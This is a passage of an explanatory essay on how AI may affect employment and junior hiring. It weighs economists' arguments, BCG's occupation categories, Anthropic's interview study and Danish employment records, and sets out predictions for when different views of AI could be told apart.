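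The economist Claudia Sahm, who once worked for Furman, raises an objection that is harder to answer. In a Bloomberg Opinion reply summarised in iFeng's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”，奥巴马前顾问引爆论战* (2026), she argues that Furman looks at the council's tasks and overlooks its mission, which is above all to stop bad ideas. Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel prize, used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo on the council's staff in the 1960s opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. In Sahm's experience, staff on loan from universities object more often than political appointees because they have less to lose. She also found that junior staff were often the best at noticing that something was wrong, because they hadn't yet absorbed all the profession's doctrines.

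A model can list objections to a canal plan, but someone has to ask for them and then be willing to press them on a President who likes the plan. A council of ten would have fewer people to do that.

Sahm's other example is a research question from near the end of the Obama administration, when the President wanted to know why almost half of Americans still couldn't meet a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. Nobody had a good answer, and the staff went through every dataset they could find and wrote several memos. Sahm thinks AI would have sped up the data work without producing a better answer. Her view fits the description of AI as strong at checkable work, though nobody has tested today's models on the question.

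Casey Mulligan, who served on the council under President Trump, saw the opposite of what Furman predicts. He built AI tools at two federal offices and says the offices then needed more economists, because faster and better research increased demand for it. The two claims are compatible, because Furman estimates how many people it would take to produce the same work as before, and Mulligan describes what happened when people could ask for more. If all 35 staff stayed and each produced 3.5 times as much, the President would have no more time to read their memos, but other agencies might want them.

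Everyone in this dispute relies mainly on personal experience and has something at stake. Furman runs Econvitals, a largely AI-written website about the economy, and some of his critics once held the jobs he would cut.

### How juniors learn

Furman worries about people who learn by doing the work that AI could take over. He thinks AI could now do most of his own junior job at the council, but he says the experience and mentorship he gained there made him who he is. Sahm points out that members of Furman's staff went on to found the Yale Budget Lab and run economic policy at the Treasury.

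Harker (2026), who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade, describes AI in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* as cutting the subsidy that paid for training entry-level workers. In an invented example, a junior lawyer costs her firm $150,000 a year, plus $50,000 of senior lawyers' time to supervise her. If her drafts are worth $180,000, training her costs the firm only $20,000. If AI can produce most of those drafts and hers are now worth $60,000, training her costs $140,000, even though she is as able as before and the firm may need experienced lawyers as much as ever.

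Handing juniors' work to AI can hurt their learning even when the work seems trivial. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a company that decided it did not need junior analysts because executives could now query its databases with AI. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries.

A firm can train people in other ways. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) describes a law firm where junior and senior lawyers now review AI's drafts together so that the juniors develop judgement. That takes up senior lawyers' time, so it doesn't restore the subsidy. Sahm and Furman agree that having juniors supervise AI all day would be wasteful. Sahm thinks employers can choose how to design juniors' jobs, whatever AI is able to do. Furman likewise treats whether AI could replace staff and whether it should as separate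 questions.

### Where cheaper work could create demand

Emerson and colleagues are among the few who have tried to sort all occupations by how much demand for their work could grow. They first estimate how much of each role AI could automate. For roles above 40 percent, they ask whether AI would replace people or assist them, and whether customers would buy more of the work if it became cheaper. They sort roles below 40 percent into two other categories.

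| BCG's category | Share of US jobs (percent) | Expected effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 5 | AI assists people, and demand can grow | software engineers, many lawyers |
| Rebalanced | 14 | AI assists people, but demand is limited | academic researchers, content marketers |
| Divergent | 12 | AI replaces people in some tasks, but demand can grow | insurance sales agents, IT support technicians |
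| Substituted | 12 | AI replaces people, and demand is limited | some financial analysts, call-centre staff |
| Enabled | 23 | AI helps with 25 to 40 percent of the work | clinical assistants, laboratory technicians |
| Limited exposure | 34 | AI changes little | physicians, teachers |

The category largely determines the forecast. For a role with 100,000 jobs and 60 percent automation potential, the method counts 60,000 jobs as vulnerable if the role is "substituted" and none if it is "amplified". If the role is "divergent", an allowance for growing demand reduces the number to between 30,000 and 60,000. Across all roles, Emerson and colleagues estimate that AI could eliminate 10 to 15 percent of American jobs in five years or more.

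Forecasters can judge demand partly from how an industry's output has responded to price changes, and partly from job openings that stay unusually high. Both are rough guides. Output can rise for reasons unrelated to price, as it did in software when computers spread, and an industry's response to prices may not apply to a particular occupation within it. Forecasters can also consider whether the supply of workers could grow. Licences and long training can prevent this, so extra demand for lawyers might raise their pay more than their employment.

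The sorting assumes that AI isn't yet a general reasoning technology, so it can't test whether AI is one. A task counts as automatable only if it follows established rules and requires no open-ended reasoning. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that the categories would change substantially if AI could reliably do work that requires judgement. Software engineers might then become "divergent", with fewer but more senior people producing more software. The analysis dates from April 2026, before the latest models. BCG also sells advice to companies reorganising around AI.

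### What Anthropic's customers report

In November 2026, Anthropic published *Working with AI*, which is unrelated to the earlier study of Microsoft's Copilot with the same title. The researchers interviewed 66 people at 58 American companies, including law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers and trucking companies. Two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position, according to Neely. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies had hired more people, mainly to introduce the AI tools.

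One company cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90 percent after an agent began checking documents against the company's approval rules. This work can be checked but isn't software development, so the case is evidence against the narrowest version of the view that AI is a coding tool.

Other reductions in hiring could come from AI as a coding tool. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers classified about 100 programs that companies had built with AI, and 80 percent automated work that people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets. Huxiu describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed but built software to monitor filtration rates. If that program saves the plant from hiring another inspector, AI has reduced hiring outside software just by writing code. To tell whether a reduction came from AI as a coding tool or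 as a general reasoning technology, researchers would need to know whether AI wrote a program that did the work or did the work itself.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because Anthropic chose the companies for variety and all of them use its products. Managers also had to guess how many people they would have hired without AI, and developers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about a much simpler question. Some of the lost work would not appear in American employment data. Huxiu reports that nine companies had reduced outsourcing of tasks such as software development, customer service and legal work, and Faisal notes that offshore contractors were hit particularly hard.

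Anthropic reports larger changes among its own staff. The entry-level share of its technical hires has fallen from nearly 30 to 9 percent since March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. The number of entry-level hires need not have fallen as sharply. A company that went from 1,000 technical hires a year to 3,000 would have hired about 300 juniors before and 270 after. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned why Anthropic had published the report shortly before it was expected to go public.

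Wilmers and colleagues also found gains outside programming, with more sales per salesperson and more contracts processed. They followed the same employees over time, so changes in staff can't explain the gains. But sales also rise when demand for the product grows, so the sales figures are weak evidence about AI's ability.

### Danish employment records

Denmark has much better data, because researchers can link surveys about AI to official records of pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including law, accounting, journalism and software development. It compares people who used AI chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. As of December 2024, chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out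 an average effect larger than 2 percent. None of the 11 occupations, including software development, showed a significant change.

AI had still changed the work. Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. About 17 percent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Humlum and Vestergaard also found the same decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the United States. But the decline did not come from firms that had adopted chatbots, which suggests that something else caused at least part of it.

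A later Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), does find a fall in hiring. It projected each firm's employment from the firm's growth in 2021 and 2022, then compared how far below that path employment fell at firms that first used AI in 2023 and at non-adopters. Adopters had fallen 6 percent further behind after two years and 11 percent by late 2025. The whole gap came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. At adopting firms, employment fell about 25 percent below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7 percent in other occupations.

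The later data explain only part of the disagreement, because the 6 percent gap had opened by about the time Humlum and Vestergaard's records end. The studies also cover different firms and define adoption differently. Bonin and colleagues ask whether a firm uses AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard ask whether workers use chatbots and whether employers encourage it.

A firm can also fall below trend without shrinking or dismissing anyone. A firm with 100 employees that grew 10 percent a year would have 133 after three years. If growth slowed to 5 percent, it would have 116, or 13 percent below trend. Firms that grew unusually fast after the pandemic might have slowed down anyway. If such firms were also more likely to adopt AI, the method would attribute some of that slowdown to AI. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap.

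Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI, but this appears to have had little effect on employment in the economy as a whole. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the Danish central bank, infers that the people these firms would have hired found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

American graduates may have done the same. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed didn't change the result. However, a law graduate who takes a job in a café isn't in either group, so professional hiring could have declined without raising either measure.

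### What each description predicts for hiring

All three descriptions can explain some decline in junior hiring, so the decline to date doesn't show which is right. They differ more on which juniors lose out and whether experienced people do too.

| | Coding tool | General reasoning technology | Strong at checkable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring outside software | falls where a cheap program can do routine work | falls in most professions that work at a computer | falls where someone can quickly check the result |
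| Hiring of experienced professionals | changes little | slows as AI takes on harder decisions | holds up or grows |
| Effect of better models | more and cheaper programs | AI moves into more senior work | little change in open-ended work until developers can grade it |

Past delays give a rough idea of when these differences should appear. Employment of American coders fell noticeably behind about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The Danish adopters took two years to fall 6 percent behind and almost three to fall 11 percent behind. Anthropic released its office agent, Cowork, in January 2026, so if office agents affect hiring after similar delays, the effects should become visible between mid-2027 and the end of 2028.

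If AI is mainly a coding tool, firms should by then still be hiring junior lawyers, accountants and analysts roughly in line with demand for their services, except where custom programs have taken over routine tasks. A widespread fall in hiring at firms whose AI agents do the professional work themselves would be hard to reconcile with that view.

The other two descriptions will take longer to tell apart, perhaps until 2029 or 2030, because their predictions differ mainly for experienced staff, whom companies are slower to replace. Financial analysts should provide an early test, because BCG expects limited demand for some of their work and much of it needs no licence. If AI can reason well about open-ended questions, firms will probably begin to hire fewer experienced analysts, but if it is strong only at checkable work, they will probably cut hiring mainly among juniors. Lawyers will be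 a slower test, since licensing and liability could keep them employed long after AI could do most of their reasoning. All these dates could come sooner if firms adopt newer agents faster than they adopted chatbots.
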